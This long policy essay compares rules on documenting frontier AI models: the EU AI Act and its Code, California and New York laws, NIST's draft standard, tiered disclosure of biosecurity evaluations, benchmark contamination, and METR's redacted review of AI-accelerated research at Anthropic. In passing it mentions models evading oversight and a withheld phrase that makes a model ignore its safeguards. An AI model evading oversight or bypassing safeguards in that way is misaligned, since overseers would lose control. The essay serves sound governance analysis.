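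The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk" because they could harm public health, safety or society as a whole. It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft.

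A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence, along with its weights and basic technical information, doesn't have to write the documentation for authorities and customers unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer still has to publish the training summary.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission's consolidated text labels the amended passages and shows no labels in Article 53.

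Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* (2025) lists the facts a developer should record, with boxes beside each to show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or customers, but no box for the public.

The form also varies the precision of some answers by recipient. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) to two significant figures, while national authorities and customers are told only which of several ranges it falls in, the highest being "more than 1 trillion". For the computing power used in training, national authorities get the order of magnitude and customers get nothing.

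Customers should receive the information meant for them without having to ask. Authorities must request information through the AI Office, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and limit it to what they strictly need. A developer could therefore fill in the whole form and keep it on file for years without any official reading it.

### Four facts and who receives them

The table follows four facts about a model through the Act and the Code.

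| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description and size; more detail for systemic-risk models | General description and size range | General description and size range | Nothing required |
| Training data | Sources, selection, amount, and checks for illegal or biased material | The same, with a rougher figure for the amount | Types of data, broad sources and how the developer cleaned the data | A summary of the main sources |
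| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Evaluation results | For systemic-risk models, all relevant results with methods and samples | For systemic-risk models, detailed results on request | No set item, but customers can request what they need to understand the model's limits | For some systemic-risk models, a high-level summary |

The architecture entry is less informative than it looks, because the form recommends about 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which describes most language models. *Annex XII*, on the European Commission's website, entitles customers to the architecture and the number of parameters. The form meets this requirement with the short description and a parameter range.

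The rules on evaluation results are inconsistent for ordinary models, meaning those without systemic risk. Under Article 53, a model's technical documentation includes its evaluation results. But *Annex XI* (in the Future of Life Institute's copy), which sets out the minimum contents, lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. The form also has no field for them, so the developer of an ordinary model could complete it without reporting any test scores.

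The rules are much stricter for systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include every result relevant to the systemic risks and describe how the developer ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should therefore get details that were missing from all three reports scored against STREAM in 2025.

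In the Model Report, the developer must also justify its decision to release the model. It has to explain why the risk is acceptable, what conditions would make the risk unacceptable, how it made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The developer can't redact anything from the report unless national security law requires it to.

The published version can be much less detailed. Samwald and colleagues require a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and in practice the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary. Developers may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model.

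This division does not match the two purposes of documentation. A regulator that judges a developer's conduct also needs to check the developer's evidence, so it receives the most scientific document in the system. This gives the AI Office a sound basis for questioning the developer. But other researchers can't check the tests, and the public can't see whether the AI Office asked good questions about them.

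### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only document that Article 53 requires every developer to publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template and sets out the summary's main aim, which is to help people exercise their legal rights. A newspaper can check whether its website is among the sources and decide whether to sue for breach of copyright, and people whose personal data the developer collected may find it easier to exercise their data protection rights.

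The template therefore asks for most detail where someone outside the company might have a claim:

- For content copied from the internet, developers describe their collection software and list the top 10% of domain names, measured by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- They name large public datasets.
- For licensed material they disclose little, since the owners already know about the deal.
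- They name other private datasets only if these are publicly known or they choose to reveal them.
- They give the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in one of three broad ranges.

Developers do not have to list websites outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell the owner of such a site on request whether they used it.

The Commission also expects the summary to help researchers examine a model's limitations and the harms connected with its data. Some will be able to do this, for instance by noticing that most of the listed websites are in English. But under the Act's recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and the template does not require the exact mix of sources. A researcher could not use the summary to rebuild the dataset or find out whether the model saw particular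 test questions during training.

Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. The search may have missed some, but the Act requires developers to publish the summary alongside the model, and a summary that three specialists could not find would be of little use to a member of the public, such as a photographer.

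The search took place almost seven months before the Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 are also exempt until August 2027. The five summaries therefore show what companies did while they faced no penalty, and their behaviour may improve later.

Blankvoort and colleagues propose 242 measures for judging a summary, grouped under transparency and usefulness. They consider a summary useful if the people concerned can obtain it, understand it and act on it. Measuring usefulness is sensible because a developer could fill in every field correctly and still leave readers unable to find the domain name they need in an unsearchable list of thousands.

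### Whether the EU form should be public

The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the Model Documentation Form, but does not require it. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that commented on the Code's transparency chapter three times during drafting, objects to the lack of a requirement. It argues that researchers, journalists and civil society groups need the information to take part in decisions about AI.

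The main argument for confidentiality is that it protects trade secrets. A company's methods for selecting and cleaning data may be among its biggest advantages over competitors, and a written account could help competitors copy them. Developers may also give better answers if the form is confidential, because they have less reason to be vague when they know competitors won't read it. The Act requires authorities to protect whatever they receive.

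These arguments are strong for some fields in the form and weak for others. A detailed account of data selection could be valuable to a competitor, but a 20-word description of the architecture could not, and the developer already gives that description to customers, some of whom may be competitors. Energy use may reveal something about the scale of training, but AI21 Labs published its figure in 2024. According to ODI, Hugging Face and some other organisations published reports in the EU's format soon after the Code appeared. Companies that share their models openly have fewer secrets to protect, so their example is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google.

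A public version without the most sensitive fields would address much of the objection. However, the ODI also complains that many fields are open text boxes for a "general description". Publication would make this problem more serious, because a company writing for the public could fill them with a few empty sentences. The ODI would replace the text boxes with specific criteria and require a machine-readable format, so that outsiders could compare many models at once.

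### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion in damage.

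Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, what it will do in that case, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models and who is in charge. The company must review the framework every year and give reasons for any material change within 30 days. Critics can then judge a developer against a standard, though one the developer wrote itself. In several of the earlier disputes, that standard was missing or vague.

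The second public document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a model. It covers the model's intended uses, restrictions and languages, and gives people a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can put all this in a system card. If Google released a sufficiently large model today and published its safety results weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably break this law.

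A third set of documents goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These submissions are exempt from requests under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

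SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects. They must also keep the full text for five years, but no one outside the company sees it unless the state obtains it. The EU's Code has no such rule for published summaries, but the AI Office receives the full Model Report, so the regulator can see what the summaries leave out.

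The redaction rule also has a gap, because it covers only text that a developer wrote and then removed. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can write a vaguer summary from the start and have no redactions to justify.

The duty to keep records makes later investigation possible. The EU's Code generally requires documentation to be kept for ten years from release. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) had already recommended keeping it throughout a system's development and use and for some years afterwards.

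All these duties serve accountability and risk management. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose the prompts, settings or number of questions behind a result, so a report that complies fully could be useless to someone who wants to repeat the tests. The law also requires developers to provide a way to contact them, but they don't have to reply.

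New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to a scientific standard. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, though the developers would have kept the records themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law, and the replication requirement seems to have disappeared as a result. The remaining differences mainly concern enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

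Federal law could still displace both acts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not seem to have passed such legislation as of early December 2026.

### A voluntary US standard

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted a voluntary documentation standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The July draft was open for comment until 16 September. NIST plans to publish a final version and submit it to the committees that write international standards.

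The draft covers documents for the public, which are expected to be less complete than those for customers and regulators. It mentions both purposes of documentation but defines them narrowly. Accountability means how far outsiders can examine an organisation's processes and decisions, and the definition doesn't mention consequences. Reproducibility appears under reuse, as one factor that helps people judge whether a model suits their needs. These definitions make sense for a standard that industry wants mainly to speed up adoption, but placing reproducibility under reuse treats researchers as a kind of customer.

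The minimum requirements are very low. The basic template for models has eight headings, from intended use to governance, but only the one identifying the model is compulsory. A fuller template recommends evaluation results but makes the architecture and any measure of statistical uncertainty optional. Since "recommended" items can be left out, a company could claim to meet even the fuller version without publishing a test score.

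Amironesei and Dunietz allow others to write stricter versions of their standard for particular fields, countries or levels of risk. This may be its most useful feature, because a regulator could make the optional items compulsory and everyone would already use the same headings. However, the standard covers only datasets and models, not surrounding software such as the filters that block harmful answers, so a system card would still need its own format.

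### Researchers as recipients

None of these AI laws gives independent researchers their own right to documentation, so they can read only what the public can. The EU has a panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but its members work for the regulator and can't use that information for their own papers.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), goes further. It applies to online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that one of these large platforms has not published. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results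 free of charge. If the regulator approves them, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but must then suggest another way of giving access.

This procedure has been available since October 2025. Researchers have a separate right to use data already public on the platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that right.

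The DSA ties scientific research to accountability, because researchers who apply for platform data must study systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms reduce them. A linguist who wanted the data to study slang would not qualify.

The DSA also requires platforms to publish regular reports in a set format. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), recommend similar reports for AI developers. They note that the first round of DSA reports revealed that X had at most two content moderators whose primary language was Dutch, Italian or Polish, compared with over 2,000 for English. A general statement about moderation would have hidden this. They also explain that reports alone are not enough, because social media companies had rarely given outsiders enough access to check the published figures.

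AI researchers need somewhat different access from social media researchers because they can answer many questions by testing the model itself. Much research on social media depends on records that only the platform holds, such as who saw which post. Samwald and colleagues provide for such testing in the EU's Code. Developers of systemic-risk models must usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't take action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

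The Code thus comes closer than the other AI rules to treating researchers as recipients, although they receive a model rather than a document. An evaluator who can test a model without its safeguards may learn more than they could from any report. But the developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, whereas a regulator makes the choice under the DSA. The commitment also applies only to companies that sign the Code. The ODI cites Article 40 of the DSA as a precedent for AI. The main advantage of a similar rule for AI would be that a company could not turn away a qualified critic.

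### Models used before release

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. The EU's Model Report is due when the developer puts the model on the market, and California's transparency report is due when the developer makes it available to others. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months to write code or run experiments. Meanwhile, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could damage other systems. If a company's internal models are far more capable than its products, the public documents may describe its less dangerous models.

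EU law covers some internal use of AI models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a company cannot rely on the exemption for purely internal processes if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the duties can apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to develop its successor could argue that this exclusion applies. The dispute over whether the Act covers the security tests that went wrong in 2026 raises a similar question about research.

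Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission may learn of a model before its release. The Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models, but the AI Office might not receive this description until the model's release.

California deals with internal use more directly. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and it reports the findings of its assessments to the state in the confidential summaries. The public sees the general policy but not the findings.

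Tying documents to a release can also lower their quality. Launches are rushed, and staff who also have to complete the tests are likely to hurry a report that could delay a launch. Laws could instead require reports every three months, covering any internal model that is much more capable than the company's products and has been in use for some time. Companies could withhold sensitive details for a few months to avoid revealing their plans.

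But the public might again have to wait weeks for safety results, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A short report at release and a fuller one every quarter would avoid most of this delay. Requiring a full report before any internal use would give earlier warning, but it would create a deadline for every new model and force companies to describe products they might never launch.

With quarterly reports, regulators would often have to judge a new model by the test results of an older one. That is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the company's safeguards have some margin. If AI systems speed up their own development, that margin could disappear between two reports, and companies would have to report more often.

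## Reasons to withhold, and disclosure in tiers

Developers withhold details from publication for three main reasons. A detail could help someone cause harm, publication could spoil a test by letting later models train on its questions, or competitors could profit. Several reasons can apply to the same passage, but withholding protects different people in each case, and each calls for a different substitute for the missing details. In their draft standard for NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz treat malicious use and the protection of proprietary information as separate concerns.

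### Details that could help someone cause harm

Some details are directly useful to an attacker, such as a laboratory protocol in a test question or a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Specialists call these information hazards. Other details are attention hazards, which give people ideas they might not otherwise have had. For example, a report that a model is good at virology might prompt somebody to try using it to make a weapon.

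Withholding such details usually hinders researchers more than the public. A legislator doesn't need instructions for growing a virus to judge whether a company should have released a model. But researchers can't judge a test without seeing its questions, as with Anthropic's private questions about biological weapons. Attention hazards are an exception, because the sensitive fact may be the conclusion itself, which the public needs to know in order to prepare.

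The AAIMES Network recommends withholding a dangerous dataset and instead publishing a general description, an account of how it was created and validated, and possibly some invented examples. McCaslin and colleagues show what a redacted sample question could look like. They black out the pathogen and about 1,000 words of the answer, but readers can still see the task's form and how much detail it requires. They also note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

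### Test questions that end up in training data

Contamination, which is when a model trains on the questions in a test, has become easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions, by giving each a test question and letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions, and repeated a spelling mistake in one problem.

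ERNIE averaged 85.2 across 20 benchmarks, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This adjustment may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. It may also be too lenient, because the model could have memorised other questions without reciting them. Readers therefore can't tell from either figure how good the model is.

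*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that confirms leaked questions raise scores. Researchers trained dozens of small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

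Contamination can force developers to abandon a public test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a set of 500 programming problems taken from public code. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

However, when questions are private, outside researchers can't check them for flaws. For the same test, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as marking programs that rejected correct solutions. Outsiders can check this finding because the problems are public. If a private test of dangerous abilities had similar flaws, outsiders would see only a reassuringly low score.

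Keeping questions private therefore costs researchers more than the public, who mainly need a score that still means something. Several compromises are possible:

- *M-GATE* (2026) describes a translation benchmark with a private test set, a public leaderboard and sample questions that are not part of the live test.
- The AAIMES Network suggests publishing some questions and holding back the rest. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them. The network thinks testers may have to hold back a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.
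- SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, has one set of questions that it shares with nobody. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help people find leaked copies and filter them out of training data.

SecureBio reports only overall results so that developers can't train their models to answer particular questions. As a result, readers don't get the question-by-question results they would need to compare two models most precisely.

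Contamination is a reason to withhold a test's questions and answers, but not its settings. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a private test set prevents only one cause of inflated scores, and readers still need the settings to interpret an uncontaminated score.

### Details that would help competitors

Trade secrets include test methods as well as training data, because a rival could copy the techniques that get a higher score from the same model. Amironesei and Dunietz add that facts about a dataset may reveal which products a company is developing.

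Commercial secrecy also hinders researchers more, because training data and methods help explain why a model scored as it did. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators who know the training data can infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, although sharing the data creates security and intellectual property risks.

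People are safer if nobody publishes instructions for a weapon, and test scores are more reliable if nobody publishes the questions. The public has less reason to accept trade secrets, which mainly benefit the companies that keep them, though companies might invest less in better methods if rivals could copy them at once. Developers can often withhold less by publishing a rougher fact, such as a range instead of an exact figure, and showing the full details to an outside evaluator in confidence.

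### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out such a scheme for tests of biological risk, based on discussions within the Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Tier 1 information goes to the public. Tier 2 information goes to a trusted network, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Tier 3 information stays with those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.

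The last column of the table shows where the tier may change with the result of the test.

| Tier | Item | What the Forum recommends | Depends on result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | Say what the test is meant to find out. | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field, such as virology. | No |
| 1 | High-level methods | Give the type of study and, for a benchmark, one sample question. | No |
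| 1 | Methods for public benchmarks | Publish in full. | No |
| 1 | Participants | Describe their expertise in biology and experience with AI. | No |
| 1 | Models tested | Name them, unless this would point attackers to an unusually vulnerable model. | Yes |
| 1 | Sample tasks | Publish harmless ones. | Yes |
| 1 | Method of analysis | Explain how testers calculated the results. | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Give overall scores, people's scores and the level of risk. | Yes |
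| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | Publish in full. | No |
| 1 | Limitations | Admit weaknesses, such as too few participants. | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Share the detailed attack scenarios, but keep the gravest mostly private. | Yes |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Share new techniques and sensitive or proprietary test material. | No |
| 2 | Detailed interpretation | Share what the results imply about real-world risk. | Yes |
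| 2 | Model enhancements | Share how testers improved the model's performance, for instance with extra tools. | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | Keep private until the developer fixes them or a set time passes, such as 12 months. | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Keep private, though developers may say that they excluded a field such as virology. | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators and security agencies that need them. | No |

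Some of the Forum's reasons for withholding information combine safety and business concerns. It wants training data to stay private because of misuse, attention hazards and proprietary concerns, and doesn't say which matters most. In-depth methods can belong in Tier 2 because they are either dangerous or proprietary. The proprietary reason is odd, since the trusted network can include other AI developers, who are the most likely to exploit a trade secret.

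### Canada's three audiences

The AAIMES Network's guidance, Canada's contribution to a 2026 series by the network's members, matches disclosure to the audience. The public should get enough information to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible. Trusted actors, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make the model safer.

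This resembles the Forum's scheme but has a different default. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, whereas under the Canadian guidance evaluators should maximise transparency and then decide what to hold back. The guidance's list of things to withhold covers dangerous datasets, methods of attacking models and test questions that might leak into training, but not commercial secrets. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, which is not among the Forum's items.

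### Attestation by an outside body

Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer can show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, instead of publishing them. That body writes an attestation, a signed statement confirming that it has seen the material and describing what it found. A developer that includes the attestation in its model report gets the same credit as if it had published the details.

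If a developer can't publish its prompts because they would help attackers, the outside body could read them and confirm that the testers had made a competent effort to draw out the model's abilities. If it confirmed only that it had received the prompts, readers would learn almost nothing about the quality of the test.

Attestation works better for accountability than for science. A legislator who couldn't assess the prompts may learn more from an expert's judgement of them than from the prompts themselves. A researcher with only the attestation can't reuse the method or find a mistake that the outside body missed.

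*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a partial precedent in which OpenAI let outside parties read drafts of the risk assessment for its gpt-oss model and submit criticisms and recommendations. Such reviews of a company's reasoning are less common than tests of the model itself.

### One test under the three schemes

A hypothetical developer has written 120 questions to test whether its new model could help a novice fix failed experiments with viruses. The table places ten facts about this test in the Forum's tiers.

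| Fact | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures help with failed virology experiments. | 1 | Readers need the purpose to interpret the score. |
| The model scored 54%, and 12 virologists averaged 40%. | 1 | The comparison gives the score a meaning. The developer could withhold it if it confirmed a specific new threat. |
| One sample question, with the virus blacked out | 1 | It shows the difficulty at little risk. |
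| The other 119 questions, and all the answers | 3 | They contain dangerous details, and later models could train on them. |
| The prompts and tools that raised the score from 41% to 54% | 2 | Other testers could learn from them, but so could attackers. |
| The full attack scenario, including the virus and each step | 2 | Experts need it to judge whether the test is relevant, but it could serve as a plan. |
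| The detailed reasons for deciding that 54% did not call for stronger safeguards | 2 | They may reveal which results are dangerous. The overall level of risk is public. |
| A phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards | 3 | Anyone could use it until the developer fixes the problem. |
| The laboratory manuals that the developer used in training to raise the score | 3 | They could help attackers and competitors. |
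| The safety team had three days to interpret the results before release. | Not listed | It poses no hazard, so by the Forum's logic it could be public. |

The schemes disagree most clearly about the prompts and tools. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish a detailed account of these, with sample prompts if possible. The AAIMES Network also counts prompts and settings as basic information, unless they would help someone attack a model. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publication, but it found no consensus. It suggests that developers publish general principles or the number of hours they spent.

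The disagreement about the attack scenario is smaller than it looks. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability the attacker would need from the model. Their example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. A developer could publish this and keep the virus and the steps private, as the Forum recommends.

For the public, the most important disagreement is about whether the developer must publish the reasons for its decision. STREAM would require it to publish how much each test contributed to its conclusion, while the Forum's scheme would let it publish only the scores and the level of risk. The developer in the example may have decided that good written advice is not enough to make a novice competent in a laboratory. That reason is harmless to publish, and people need it to challenge the decision.

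STREAM is also the only one of the three schemes to ask how long the team had to interpret the results.

### Whether hazard alone can decide the tier

Because of contamination, a tier can't depend only on how dangerous the information is. If it could, a company and its critics could in principle agree on every placement. The Forum's tiers place the developer among the safest recipients, but the developer is also the party that could train on the test questions. SecureBio therefore doesn't give companies the answers to the private tests it runs for them.

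Disclosure also depends on the results. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This could prevent misuse, but it gives the public the least detail about the most dangerous models, whose release people have the most reason to question.

The developer also usually assigns the tiers, and it has commercial reasons to prefer secrecy. In the example, it could say that its prompts are too dangerous to publish when it really wants to keep them from a rival. It could also omit the three days because they are embarrassing. A reader who saw only the published report could not detect either motive.

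One reply is that the developer should state a reason for each omission and let an independent body check it. A developer who gave a false reason would then have to convince someone who had read the missing passage. California already requires developers to justify their redactions, but SecureBio's rules for its own reports are stricter. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

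This reply is convincing only if the outside body is free to publish its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, but warns that an exit clause could let a developer block adverse findings altogether. Redactions can also remove the evidence readers need to assess a conclusion. METR, an independent evaluator, encountered this problem in its 2026 review of Anthropic.

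Omissions made for commercial reasons are the hardest to check. A biologist can confirm that a question is dangerous, but may not know whether a training method is valuable to a rival. The biologist can still judge whether the missing details would change the conclusion about risk, and a developer that withholds them for commercial reasons should at least have to publish that judgment.

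## Published conclusions and withheld evidence: two 2026 disclosures about the pace of AI research

In November 2026, METR and OpenAI both published information about how fast AI development is speeding up, but they withheld different things. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates leading models, published its conclusion about the pace at Anthropic but withheld most of the evidence it had found most informative. OpenAI published measurements of its own models, which outsiders could analyse. The pace matters outside the companies because when models help build their successors, everyone has less time to assess each model.

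### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gave METR access close to an employee's and left it to publish conclusions and the evidence for them. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, including facts about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

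According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes METR's list of what it received, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

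Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its evidence about them came from Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where somebody can state the goal clearly and grade the result, so it may not hold for open-ended research.

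The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8, allowing only for error in each model's score |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most fit the data about equally well |
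| Index, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier progress may look too slow, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The published figures are therefore compatible with both almost no speed-up and nearly a tripling. A reader who had only the index could reasonably settle on 1.4, but METR settled on about 2, partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

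METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that an experiment someone can now set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

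### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either there or elsewhere in the text, although it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can learn from these descriptions that more evidence exists, but they can't judge how strong it is or whether METR interpreted it well. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and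 that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz particularly regretted the redaction of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop progress from accelerating further. Without it, readers have to take METR's word that it saw no clear bottleneck.

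Outsiders still tried to test the conclusion. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist used public scores to propose another cause. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. Anthropic might have made the same change in training later, with little help from AI in the research.

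METR's findings partly support this, because METR thought causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. But it thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence rules out the simpler explanation.

Another reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump in ability when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the points quite well. dprkay could do this only because METR had published scores for internal models. From released models alone, readers could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Even a heavily redacted assessment therefore gave outsiders data to analyse, but not enough to settle the cause.

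### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages of the public version, thought it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had revealed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best product and that it did not plan to release.

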